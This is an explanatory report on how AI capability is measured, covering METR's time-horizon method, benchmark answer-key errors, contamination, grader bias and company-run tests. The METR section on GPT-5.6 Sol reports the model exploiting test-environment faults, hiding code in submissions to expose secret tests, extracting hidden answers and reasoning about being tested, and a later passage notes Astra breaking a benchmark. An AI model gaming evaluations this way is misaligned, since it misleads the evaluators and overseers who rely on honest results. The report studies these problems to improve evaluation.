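The best model in METR's original study in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. The study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about seven hours by November 2026, but the actual figure was 27 hours, almost four times as long. Going from 59 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months means one doubling every 4.2 months on average, somewhat slower than METR's figure of 3.6 months. This comparison is rough because the two endpoints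 come from different sets of tasks.

The new tasks are still largely about software. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old set, along with more open-ended tasks. The 27-hour figure applies to work that a program or a clear rule can check. METR tested judgement separately, and models were weaker at it.

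The 80% horizon is probably much shorter than the 50% horizon of 27 hours, because in the original study 80% horizons were about a fifth as long. If that ratio still holds, the best public model completes four out of five tasks that take a professional about five hours. That would have been extraordinary in 2025, but the model is still far from reliable enough to be given a three-day project without checking its work.

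#### What the horizon leaves out about people

A time horizon converts a score into human hours, but it doesn't show whether the model or the person is better. METR's human times come from people who succeeded, so they leave out how often people fail. A model with a 50% success rate on a 27-hour task is as reliable as qualified professionals if only half of those who try the task finish it, but far less reliable if nearly all of them do.

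Direct comparisons of people and models on the same tasks avoid this problem. Kinniment and colleagues found that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. That result is more relevant to the claim that AI outperforms people than the 27-hour figure is, but it covers only a small part of computer work.

### Why 27 hours doesn't mean any 27-hour job

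The professionals METR hires see each task for the first time, as a freelancer or new employee would. Somebody who already knows the project would often need much less time, so METR thinks its human times are probably too long. Suppose a programmer who has maintained a company's billing system for years can fix a fault in four hours, while a newcomer would need 27, mostly to understand the system. METR would count this as a 27-hour task, but a model that completes it has done what the regular employee could do in half a day. Like GDPval's tasks, METR's are self-contained, so they don't test whether a model can find out something that only a colleague knows.

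Horizons also vary enormously between kinds of work. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though they were growing at similar rates. At that ratio, a 27-hour horizon on software would correspond to 16 to 40 minutes on visual computer use. The gap has probably changed since, because computer use has been a priority for the big developers. But results on the desktop workflows of OSWorld 2.0, discussed earlier, suggest that it is still large. Those workflows take people about 1.6 hours each, and GPT-6 Astra probably completed fewer than half of them in full, so its 50% horizon on such work may well be shorter than 1.6 hours.

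For some work, human time hardly predicts whether AI succeeds, so a time horizon isn't useful. On the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, AI did no worse on long projects than on short ones. Nguyen and Fithian cite two similar findings, one for questions about videos and one for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such cases, *β* in the formula is close to zero, so small differences in success produce huge differences in the horizon. With *β* = 0.1, a model that completes 45% of two-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 30 minutes. If it completes 55%, the horizon is eight hours. With GPT-5's *β* of 0.57, the same change would move the horizon only from about 1.6 to 2.6 hours.

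Even within AI research, where METR's tasks should be most relevant, everyday work looks harder for models than those tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons at 80% success with horizons from data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal AI use. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style figures from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability, so some of the gap may come from that conversion. Still, according to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks that employees give them than on METR's original tasks.

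### How METR ran out of long tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks than that. If the model solves nearly everything, the curve crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on the curve's assumed shape.

By early 2026, a shortage of difficult tasks was becoming a problem. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. METR had enlarged the set in January, but said it still had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do.

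In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimate of at least 16 hours and a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. If a model solves three of five tasks, its true success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anything from 15% to 95%, so five tasks are too few to estimate precisely the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, progress from 8.5 to 55 hours would take almost ten months.

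A shortage of long tasks can push an estimate down as well as up. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by the pseudonymous critic shash42, examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model had solved almost 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, give or take 15 points, which suggests a horizon longer than an hour. But it had solved none of the tasks that take two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole fitted curve. A few more tasks, or slightly easier ones, could have changed the result noticeably. METR (2026) listed the choice of tasks as a major source of uncertainty, one that could often shift estimates by a factor of two in either direction.

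#### Why longer tasks are expensive

METR could fix this by adding longer tasks, but *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* points out that these are increasingly expensive to build and validate. Suppose METR wants four successful human attempts at a 30-hour task, half of the people fail, and everyone works for about 30 hours. METR would have to pay for 240 hours of skilled work, or $24,000 at $100 an hour, to time that one task. Timing a half-hour task the same way would cost $400. Finding people is also harder for longer tasks, since few good engineers want to spend most of a week on a test exercise.

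Someone also has to design the task. METR wants a coherent piece of work that can't be split into independent parts, so it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem. The scoring program has to accept every valid solution, including ones the designer didn't think of, and reject every shortcut. Projects that take people months usually also involve colleagues and changing plans, which a self-contained task can't include.

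If horizons double every 3.6 months, a new set of tasks four times as long as the old ones stays useful for only about seven months longer. METR's November tasks raised the maximum horizon that can be measured, but the estimated human times for the longest of them are less reliable than measured times. After the next few doublings, these tasks would also be too short.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

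Task length wasn't the only difficulty. In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the 228-task set and found that the model often broke the rules. It exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade, and it did so more often than any public model METR had tested in the same basic harness. METR normally counts such attempts as failures. This time the choice determined the answer:

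| Treatment of rule-breaking attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The longest estimate is about 24 times the shortest, a gap equal to 16 months of progress at the current pace. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR, which needed OpenAI's approval to publish the text, did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

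The spread is so large because the few long tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. When METR left out the rule-breaking attempts, several of these tasks had no data left. The remaining results could fit a curve that crosses 50% at two days of work or at several years.

Each treatment also has a bias. An employer would prefer METR's usual rule, since a model that cheats on a test hasn't done the work. But the model might have solved the task honestly without the loophole, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting the attempts as successes is too generous, because it credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out may make the remaining tasks too easy, because models may cheat more often on tasks they can't otherwise solve.

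METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on results OpenAI had shared from other benchmarks. These led METR to believe that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research. That conclusion is sensible, but the time horizon added little to what people already knew about Sol. METR also thinks that the prompt and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a different harness might have produced fewer disputed attempts and a narrower range.

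Anyone quoting a time horizon for a recent model should therefore say how the testers treated rule-breaking, because the same Sol data could have led to a headline of "270 hours" or "11 hours".

### How errors in the human times affect the result

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known in its calculation, though it often comes from a handful of people or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the confidence intervals for the models' horizons became only 14% wider. Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, because some human times are too long and others too short.

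Errors that are all in the same direction don't cancel out. People differ a lot in how fast they work. If the speed of METR's testers as a group differed from that of typical professionals by a similar amount, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to the November tasks, a horizon of 27 hours could really be 12 or 62.

METR times only successful attempts, which probably makes the horizons too short. If one engineer finishes a task in five hours and another gives up after twelve, the recorded time is five hours, although a typical engineer evidently needs longer. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%, so a ten-hour horizon would become about 13 to 15 hours. METR's use of people without prior context has the opposite effect if the comparison is with an experienced employee, and nobody has measured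 how far the two effects offset each other.

The doubling time is much more certain than the level of the horizons. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the growth from one model to the next doesn't change. Growth is also so fast that even a large error in the level has little effect on the estimated date when models reach a given horizon. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts that date by a bit more than four months.

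Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. If so, horizons are growing faster than METR's trend shows. Suppose the human times are right for one-hour tasks, but those for eight-hour tasks come from experts who are twice as fast as the people who did the short ones. By the same standard, the long tasks would take 16 hours. If horizons appeared to grow from one hour to eight in a year, doubling every four months, they would actually have grown from one hour to 16, doubling every three months.

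### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, so the step from three minutes to 30 looks as large as the step from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two steps are equally hard for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solve it, then related that difficulty to human time with a flexible curve instead of the straight line that METR's formula assumes.

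The straight line was roughly right over most of the range but wrong between 2 and 30 minutes, where the curve is almost flat. A task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes a few minutes, so models' horizons grew severalfold in this range even though the models improved little. The flexible curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did, on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used.

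The correction makes little difference for today's models. It mainly changes the estimates for models from the period of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest models in the data. But difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond a day of human work, so the next doubling, from 27 to 54 hours, could be much easier or much harder than the last one.

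Gregory Lewis makes a more general objection in an August 2026 essay, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. Lewis argues that no scale of capability has equal units. A metre is the same length anywhere on a ladder, but there is no comparable way to show that going from one-hour to two-hour tasks is as big an improvement as going from 10-hour to 20-hour tasks. Plotting the same models on another reasonable scale could produce a curve that bends up or flattens out. On this view, the straight line on METR's chart partly results from the choice of axis.

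Nguyen and Fithian offer a partial reply by showing that data can count for or against a scale. They also estimated each model's ability directly from its successes and failures, without converting it into human time. After they stretched and shifted this ability scale to fit METR's chart, the two sets of points were almost identical (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). So the regular growth doesn't depend only on the choice of human time as the unit.

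It does, however, depend on log odds, a scale on which an improvement from 50% to 73% on a task counts about as much as one from 88% to 95%. That scale is a convenient convention, and another researcher could reasonably choose a different one. Lewis therefore seems right that "AI has become ten times as capable in a year" has no definite meaning.

A time horizon can be useful even if equal steps on its scale don't represent equal gains in capability. "The best model now completes half of the checkable software tasks that take a professional 27 hours" describes which work gets done, and whether it is true doesn't depend on the scale used to chart it. A firm deciding what to delegate needs a statement like this about its own kind of work, at the reliability it requires. A forecaster also needs the trend on METR's tasks to continue, and its regularity since 2019 is decent evidence that it will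 for the next few doublings.

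## How to audit a published score

METR published three very different time horizons from the same runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted rule-breaking. Most companies and testers publish a single number. To judge how far to trust that number, a reader can check who marked the work, whether the answer key is right, whether the model had already seen the questions, who ran the test, and whether anyone else could repeat it.

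### Who marked the work

A program can check whether a formal proof is valid or whether an agent updated the right customer record, but a marketing plan needs a judge. Testers use either people who work in the field or other AI models.

Human experts are expensive and often disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader for GDPval that agreed with a human expert 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Despite the similar rates, the grader's errors differ from the experts'. Averaging over many comparisons removes most of the disagreement caused by personal taste, but not the bias of a model that overrates attractive files every time. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge, for example, accepted nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's freelance work as people did. A good report therefore shows whether the judge is more lenient than people on average,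 as well as how often the two agree.

Model judges can also be swayed by the order in which they receive two answers. Doroshenko's newsletter of benchmark results lists a test of 27 models for this bias, in which even the best model changed its verdict in 19.8% of cases when the answers swapped places. Testers can randomise the order so that neither model benefits, but this pulls win rates slightly towards 50%. If the verdict depends only on order in 20% of comparisons, and model A wins 60% of the rest, A's recorded win rate is 58% (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50%). Random ordering doesn't correct for a preference for long or confident answers, which could distort the results more.

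An AI judge may also give higher scores to work from its own model family. Artificial Analysis uses judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for a benchmark of legal work. It checked each judge for this bias and found it was minimal, but the check wouldn't detect a preference shared by all three.

#### GDPval-AA

GDPval-AA, the version of GDPval that Artificial Analysis runs, uses the 220 public tasks but compares models only with each other, not with professionals.

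Each model does every task once, with a web browser and the ability to run code. Artificial Analysis then pairs up the results and labels them A and B at random. One of three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) gets the task, the reference files and both results, and picks the better one. Tasks with audio or video always go to Gemini. Artificial Analysis turns the verdicts into Elo ratings like those of chess players. On the usual Elo scale, the probability that a model rated *R*₁ beats one rated *R*₂ is

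1/(1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists these ratings among the leaders in late 2026:

| Place | Model | Rating | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 1866 | ±26 |
| 2 | Muse Wonder Full (max) | 1857 | ±25 |
| 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 1838 | ±23 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1830 | ±27 |

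The five models are close. Opus 5.5 should beat Fable 5.2 in about 55% of comparisons, and the margins of error are wide enough that any of the five could be the best.

The two scoring methods can produce opposite rankings, and OpenAI and Anthropic each published the version on which its own model was ahead. In OpenAI's list from April, GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 83.0% to 80.3%. On GDPval-AA, Doroshenko reports a rating of about 1753 for Opus 4.7, and Anthropic's launch table for that model lists GPT-5.4 at 1674. These ratings imply that Opus 4.7 would win about 61% of direct comparisons.

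Both rankings could be right, since they used different harnesses, judges and opponents. Suppose one model's work is slightly better than the professional's on 83% of tasks, and another's is much better on 80% but poor on the rest. The first model beats professionals more often, but the second wins most direct comparisons between the two models.

GDPval-AA can't show whether AI outperforms people because it compares AI models only with each other. Artificial Analysis could fix this by including the professionals' original work in the same comparisons.

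Ratings from different versions of GDPval-AA aren't comparable. The first version had one judge, Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis reset the rating scale in June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. The gap between Opus 4.7's 1753 in April and Fable 5.2's 1830 in November therefore doesn't measure seven months of progress.

### Whether the answer key is right

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong) sorts the faults in benchmark questions into three kinds: ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys, and grading errors, such as a program that rejects "4.00" because the key has "4".

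Even well-known tests contain such mistakes. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder, who gave 5,406 of MMLU's exam questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Of the 69 questions they identified as disputed, 63 had the wrong official answer. The models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases.

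Those 63 errors are 1.2% of the questions, so a model that answered everything correctly would score at most 98.8%. A model that scored 99.5% must have matched some of the key's wrong answers, which would suggest that it had seen the key. The true error rate may be higher, because comparing the models' answers with the key can't reveal a mistake that appears in both.

If 1% of a test's questions are faulty, it hardly matters when models score 60%. But once the best models score 97% and 98%, those questions can determine which one comes first.

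#### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a leading programming benchmark, in February 2026, partly because of such faults. The benchmark has 500 tasks in which a model fixes a bug in a real open-source project, and a set of tests checks whether the fix works. OpenAI had helped create it in 2024 and had paid developers to screen the tasks.

In its later audit, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required the repair to be written in a particular way that the task didn't specify, and others checked for features that the task didn't request. OpenAI also found that leading models, including its own, could reproduce some of the original repairs from memory. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

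The 59.4% rate of faulty tests doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that its model had trouble with. But about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, have faulty tests. A model that wrote good repairs for every task but failed all the faulty tests would score about 84%. To score higher, it would have to guess an unstated requirement or remember the original repair. Above 84%, a rising score could therefore partly reflect better memory of the benchmark.

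#### Audits by outsiders

In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews. Elliot Stewart describes it in the October 8 edition of *The Epoch Brief* as an initiative to provide consistent information on benchmark quality. Each review gives one of three verdicts: verified, flawed, or not enough information. The Remote Labor Index received the third. Epoch's own tests have problems too. In the same month, it reported that GPT-6 Astra had found a creative way to break its board game benchmark.

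AI can do some of this checking. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they built to check each task in a benchmark for missing instructions, unlisted software requirements, and graders that reject valid answers. Audits can also be wrong. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) audited their own work on safety benchmarks and showed that an audit's conclusion could result from technical details that readers can't see. An auditor who calls a question faulty should therefore publish the question and the reason, unless the question has to stay private.

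Developers often repair a benchmark and keep its name, so a reader should check the version number. Terminal-Bench 4.1, for example, has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but updated grading programs, so the same model can score differently on the two versions.

### Whether the model had seen the questions

Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions or their answers. It can happen without cheating, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where people discuss published benchmarks.

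One way to detect it is to compare old questions with new ones. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI was concerned that its models had been exposed to the older vulnerabilities, so it built a second set from vulnerabilities of the previous three months:

| Test set | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100.0% | 78.5% |
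| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 39.0% | 5.5% |

Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the newer vulnerabilities could also be harder to exploit. But the perfect score clearly doesn't mean that Astra can exploit any vulnerability. Astra's advantage over Sol is also larger on the new set, where its score is seven times Sol's, compared with 1.3 times on the old set. If contamination inflated the old scores, they understated the progress between the two models.

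A model can also find the answers during the test. When METR tested Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. An agent with web access could search for a published solution. The best way to detect this is to read a sample of the model's attempts, because the final answer looks the same whether the model worked it out or found it.

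#### Private and semi-private questions

Keeping the questions secret prevents much of this. For example, Artificial Analysis runs AutomationBench on private tasks, while GDPval's public tasks have been downloadable since September 2025.

Test questions are hard to keep secret when another company runs the model. Testers can run a model with published weights on their own computers, but a commercial model runs on the company's servers, so the company receives every question. ARC Prize calls its question set for commercial models semi-private for this reason. The set stays uncontaminated only if the company doesn't train on the questions, and testers usually have to trust the company on that.

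Private questions also make errors harder to find. *Every benchmark is broken*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes running benchmarks like open-source software, where anybody can report a fault and submit a correction. It concedes that open checking conflicts with keeping questions private. A reasonable compromise is to publish a random sample of the tasks, let outside experts inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement, and replace the questions regularly.

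Even if a test's tasks are kept completely secret, a company can train a model on thousands of similar ones. The resulting improvement is real for an employer whose work resembles those tasks, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle other work.

### Who ran the test

Companies have an obvious interest in a good score, but that doesn't mean they invent them. Epoch AI compared companies' own scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, with its own runs of the same models:

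| Model | Company's score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

All three differences are small enough to be due to chance, and Mistral had reported a lower score than Epoch found. But these are older models on a simple multiple-choice test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* points out that testers make choices at every stage that can change the result, and a long agent task involves many more of these choices.

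A company can also make a model look better by choosing which results to publish. In Astra's launch table, OpenAI used each model's highest score at any level of reasoning effort. If a model is equally good at six levels and each score has an independent random error of two points, the highest of the six will be about 2.5 points too high on average. The company also chooses the benchmarks, and readers won't notice that one has been left out unless they remember it from the last launch.

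#### OpenAI and FrontierMath

An independent benchmark may also have ties to a company whose models it tests. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch released the benchmark in November 2024 but didn't disclose OpenAI's role until December, when OpenAI announced a record score on it for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI owns the 300 problems it originally commissioned and has access to the solutions, except for 50 that Epoch withheld.

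Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied in January 2025 that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for transparency. Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

A company could benefit from the solutions without training on them, for example by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one that does best. Because some solutions were withheld from OpenAI, Epoch can check whether OpenAI's models do suspiciously better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. A model can evidently do very well without coming from the company that paid for the test, since Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in OpenAI's own table. So OpenAI's access is a reason to prefer results on the problems whose solutions were withheld, but it is weak evidence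 that Astra's 97.6% is false.

### Whether anyone else can repeat it

Epoch AI publishes a full log of each run and its task definitions for several tests, so an outsider can read what the model did and run the test again. Repeating a company's result is often much harder, because the outsider may not have access to the same model.

Some models are never released, and others behave differently for customers than in the company's tests. OpenAI ran ExploitBench with Astra's usual safeguards turned off, but the Astra that customers got at launch refuses to write the kind of attacks the benchmark tests, so a researcher with an ordinary account couldn't reproduce the 100% score. OpenAI's reason for the refusals is that Astra's hacking ability meets the "Critical" threshold in its safety framework.

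To guard against misuse, some Anthropic models have certain requests answered by a weaker model. Artificial Analysis marks these entries "Default Fallback". Similarly, when OpenAI tested Fable 5.1 on a medical benchmark, it used Claude Opus 5 wherever Fable 5.1 refused to answer. The resulting score measures the two models together. If the fallback handles 10% of tasks and scores 50% on them where the main model would have scored 70%, the total falls by two points. The lower score reflects what a customer would get, but it understates what the stronger model can do.

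If a company withdraws a model during a test, the tester has results for only some of the tasks. The remaining tasks may be harder, so the tester should publish how many tasks the model completed and compare it with other models on only the tasks it completed.

#### METR and OpenAI

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its text on GPT-5.6 Sol because the evaluation used confidential information. OpenAI had given METR access to Sol's private reasoning and to a version of the model without the usual restrictions. METR understood that OpenAI would review the text only for confidential information. It considered such a review reasonable and reported that it hadn't changed the text's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

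METR also noticed that Sol often reasoned about the test environment, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would on real work.

#### METR and Anthropic

METR later got much deeper access at Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

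METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can examine one part of the evidence, an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

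METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't examine it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, and suggests that Congress should see the full report.

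Anthropic's reason is plausible, since competitors would value details of how a leading company trains its models. But secrecy also lets a company tell the public something slightly different from what it tells its evaluators. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

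METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. This protects readers, who know where the gaps are and that people who saw the evidence still reached this conclusion. METR has also criticised Anthropic before, judging in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). These are good reasons to trust METR's honesty, but they don't let anyone check its reasoning for mistakes.

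### An audit of OpenAI's claim about Astra

In the first sentence of its launch announcement, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". It then described Astra as state of the art in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. OpenAI's own table contains results for each part of the claim:

| Part of the claim | Test | Astra | Best other model listed |
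|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | Claude Fable 5.1, 65.7 |
| Computer use | OSWorld 2.0, partial score | 72.6% | Claude Opus 5, 70.2% |
| Browsing | BrowseComp | 91.5% | Claude Opus 5, 90.8% |
| Software engineering | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | Claude Fable 5.1, 55.8% |
| Software engineering | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | Claude Fable 5, 53.5% |
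| Cybersecurity | ExploitBench | 100.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 78.5% |
| Science | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, 87.8% |
| Professional work | AutomationBench | 41.4% | Claude Fable 5.1, 31.4% |

"Most intelligent" is the weakest part of OpenAI's claim. Astra came fourth of six models on the only general index in the table, which an independent firm designed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Astra does lead on hard mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles, which OpenAI could argue are better tests of intelligence.

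OpenAI's computer use results include no score for Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's newest Fable model, on OSWorld 2.0 or Agents' Last Exam. Astra beat the models OpenAI compared it with, but the strongest competitor may not have been among them.

Astra leads in browsing by 0.7 points. Even with 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be about 1.3 points, so this is effectively a tie. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark quality, recommends statistical methods for comparing models, but OpenAI's table has no margins of error.

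The software results are mixed. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so a lead of 2.1 points equals between one and two tasks. On FrontierCode, Astra was slightly behind Fable 5, even though OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction about writing clean code, similar to one it uses in Codex. On Artificial Analysis's coding agent index, OpenAI listed Astra behind Opus 5 and Fable 5.

The cybersecurity claim is well supported for Astra without safeguards. On SRE-Bench, which tests the analysis of compiled software, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt, against 55.9% for Sol and 12.5% for Opus 5. But OpenAI listed no Fable score for SRE-Bench or ExploitBench. On ExploitGym, where it listed Fable 5.1, Astra scored 42.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 30.4%.

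Most of the scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 are consistent with a set of 41 problems, on which 97.6% would be 40 correct and 87.8% would be 36. The four-problem difference could partly be luck, and OpenAI paid for the original benchmark. Astra's lead on Terminal-Bench Science, 64.6% to 52.6%, makes the claim about science more convincing because that test covers practical research work in several sciences.

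AutomationBench provides good support for the professional work claim because the ten-point lead is substantial and Zapier, rather than OpenAI, wrote the tasks. The internal design and data science tests provide less support because nobody outside OpenAI can inspect them. The Claude scores on BenchCAD, a computer-aided design test, come from a modified version, so they aren't directly comparable with Astra's.

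"Most aligned" means roughly that Astra is the model most likely to do what its users and developers intend. OpenAI includes other companies' models in only one row of its alignment results, a benchmark of safe computer use. Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of cases and Fable 5.1 in 9.5%, with both running in a generic harness. The result is promising, but it comes from a single test that is private to OpenAI. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, which makes some kinds of misbehaviour harder to detect.

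The table would have supported the narrower claim that, in September 2026, Astra led the listed models in hard mathematics, office automation and analysing compiled software, and was about level with Claude in programming.

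## Why success in frontier science does not settle the question for ordinary jobs

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. This does not establish that they can do an accountant's or a designer's work, even though most people would find that work much easier than proving a famous conjecture.

Inferring that AI can do ordinary jobs because it succeeds in frontier science assumes that whatever is easier for people is also easier for AI. Among people, ability carries over fairly well. Somebody who can prove theorems about fluid flow could probably learn bookkeeping within a year. But ability hasn't always carried over in machines. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and could do nothing else. Today's models are far more general. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solves research problems in physics and also fills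 in spreadsheets. So Deep Blue doesn't refute the inference, but it shows that the assumption needs evidence.

### The results in mathematics and physics

On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The equations describe how fluids move, and the proof shows that a fluid obeying them can reach infinite speed when a smooth outside force acts on it. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

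AI agents have also solved what *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) calls the "dying percolation conjecture". It concerns an infinite grid of pipes, each open with probability *p*. Above a critical value of *p*, the open pipes form an infinite connected network, and below it they don't. The conjecture is that no such network exists at exactly the critical value. Mathematicians had proved this in two dimensions and in eleven or more, but not in three.

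Computers have checked both proofs. The percolation proof has a version in Lean, a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a program to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. In May, an OpenAI model had also disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified that result.

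Chandra and colleagues tested AI on less famous problems. They collected 50 unpublished calculations from experts in 11 areas of theoretical physics, including fluid flow, particle physics and gravity. By their estimate, a world expert without AI could do a typical one in about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer. Each agent made one attempt at each problem and could run code. The whole test took place once with web search and once without:

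| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
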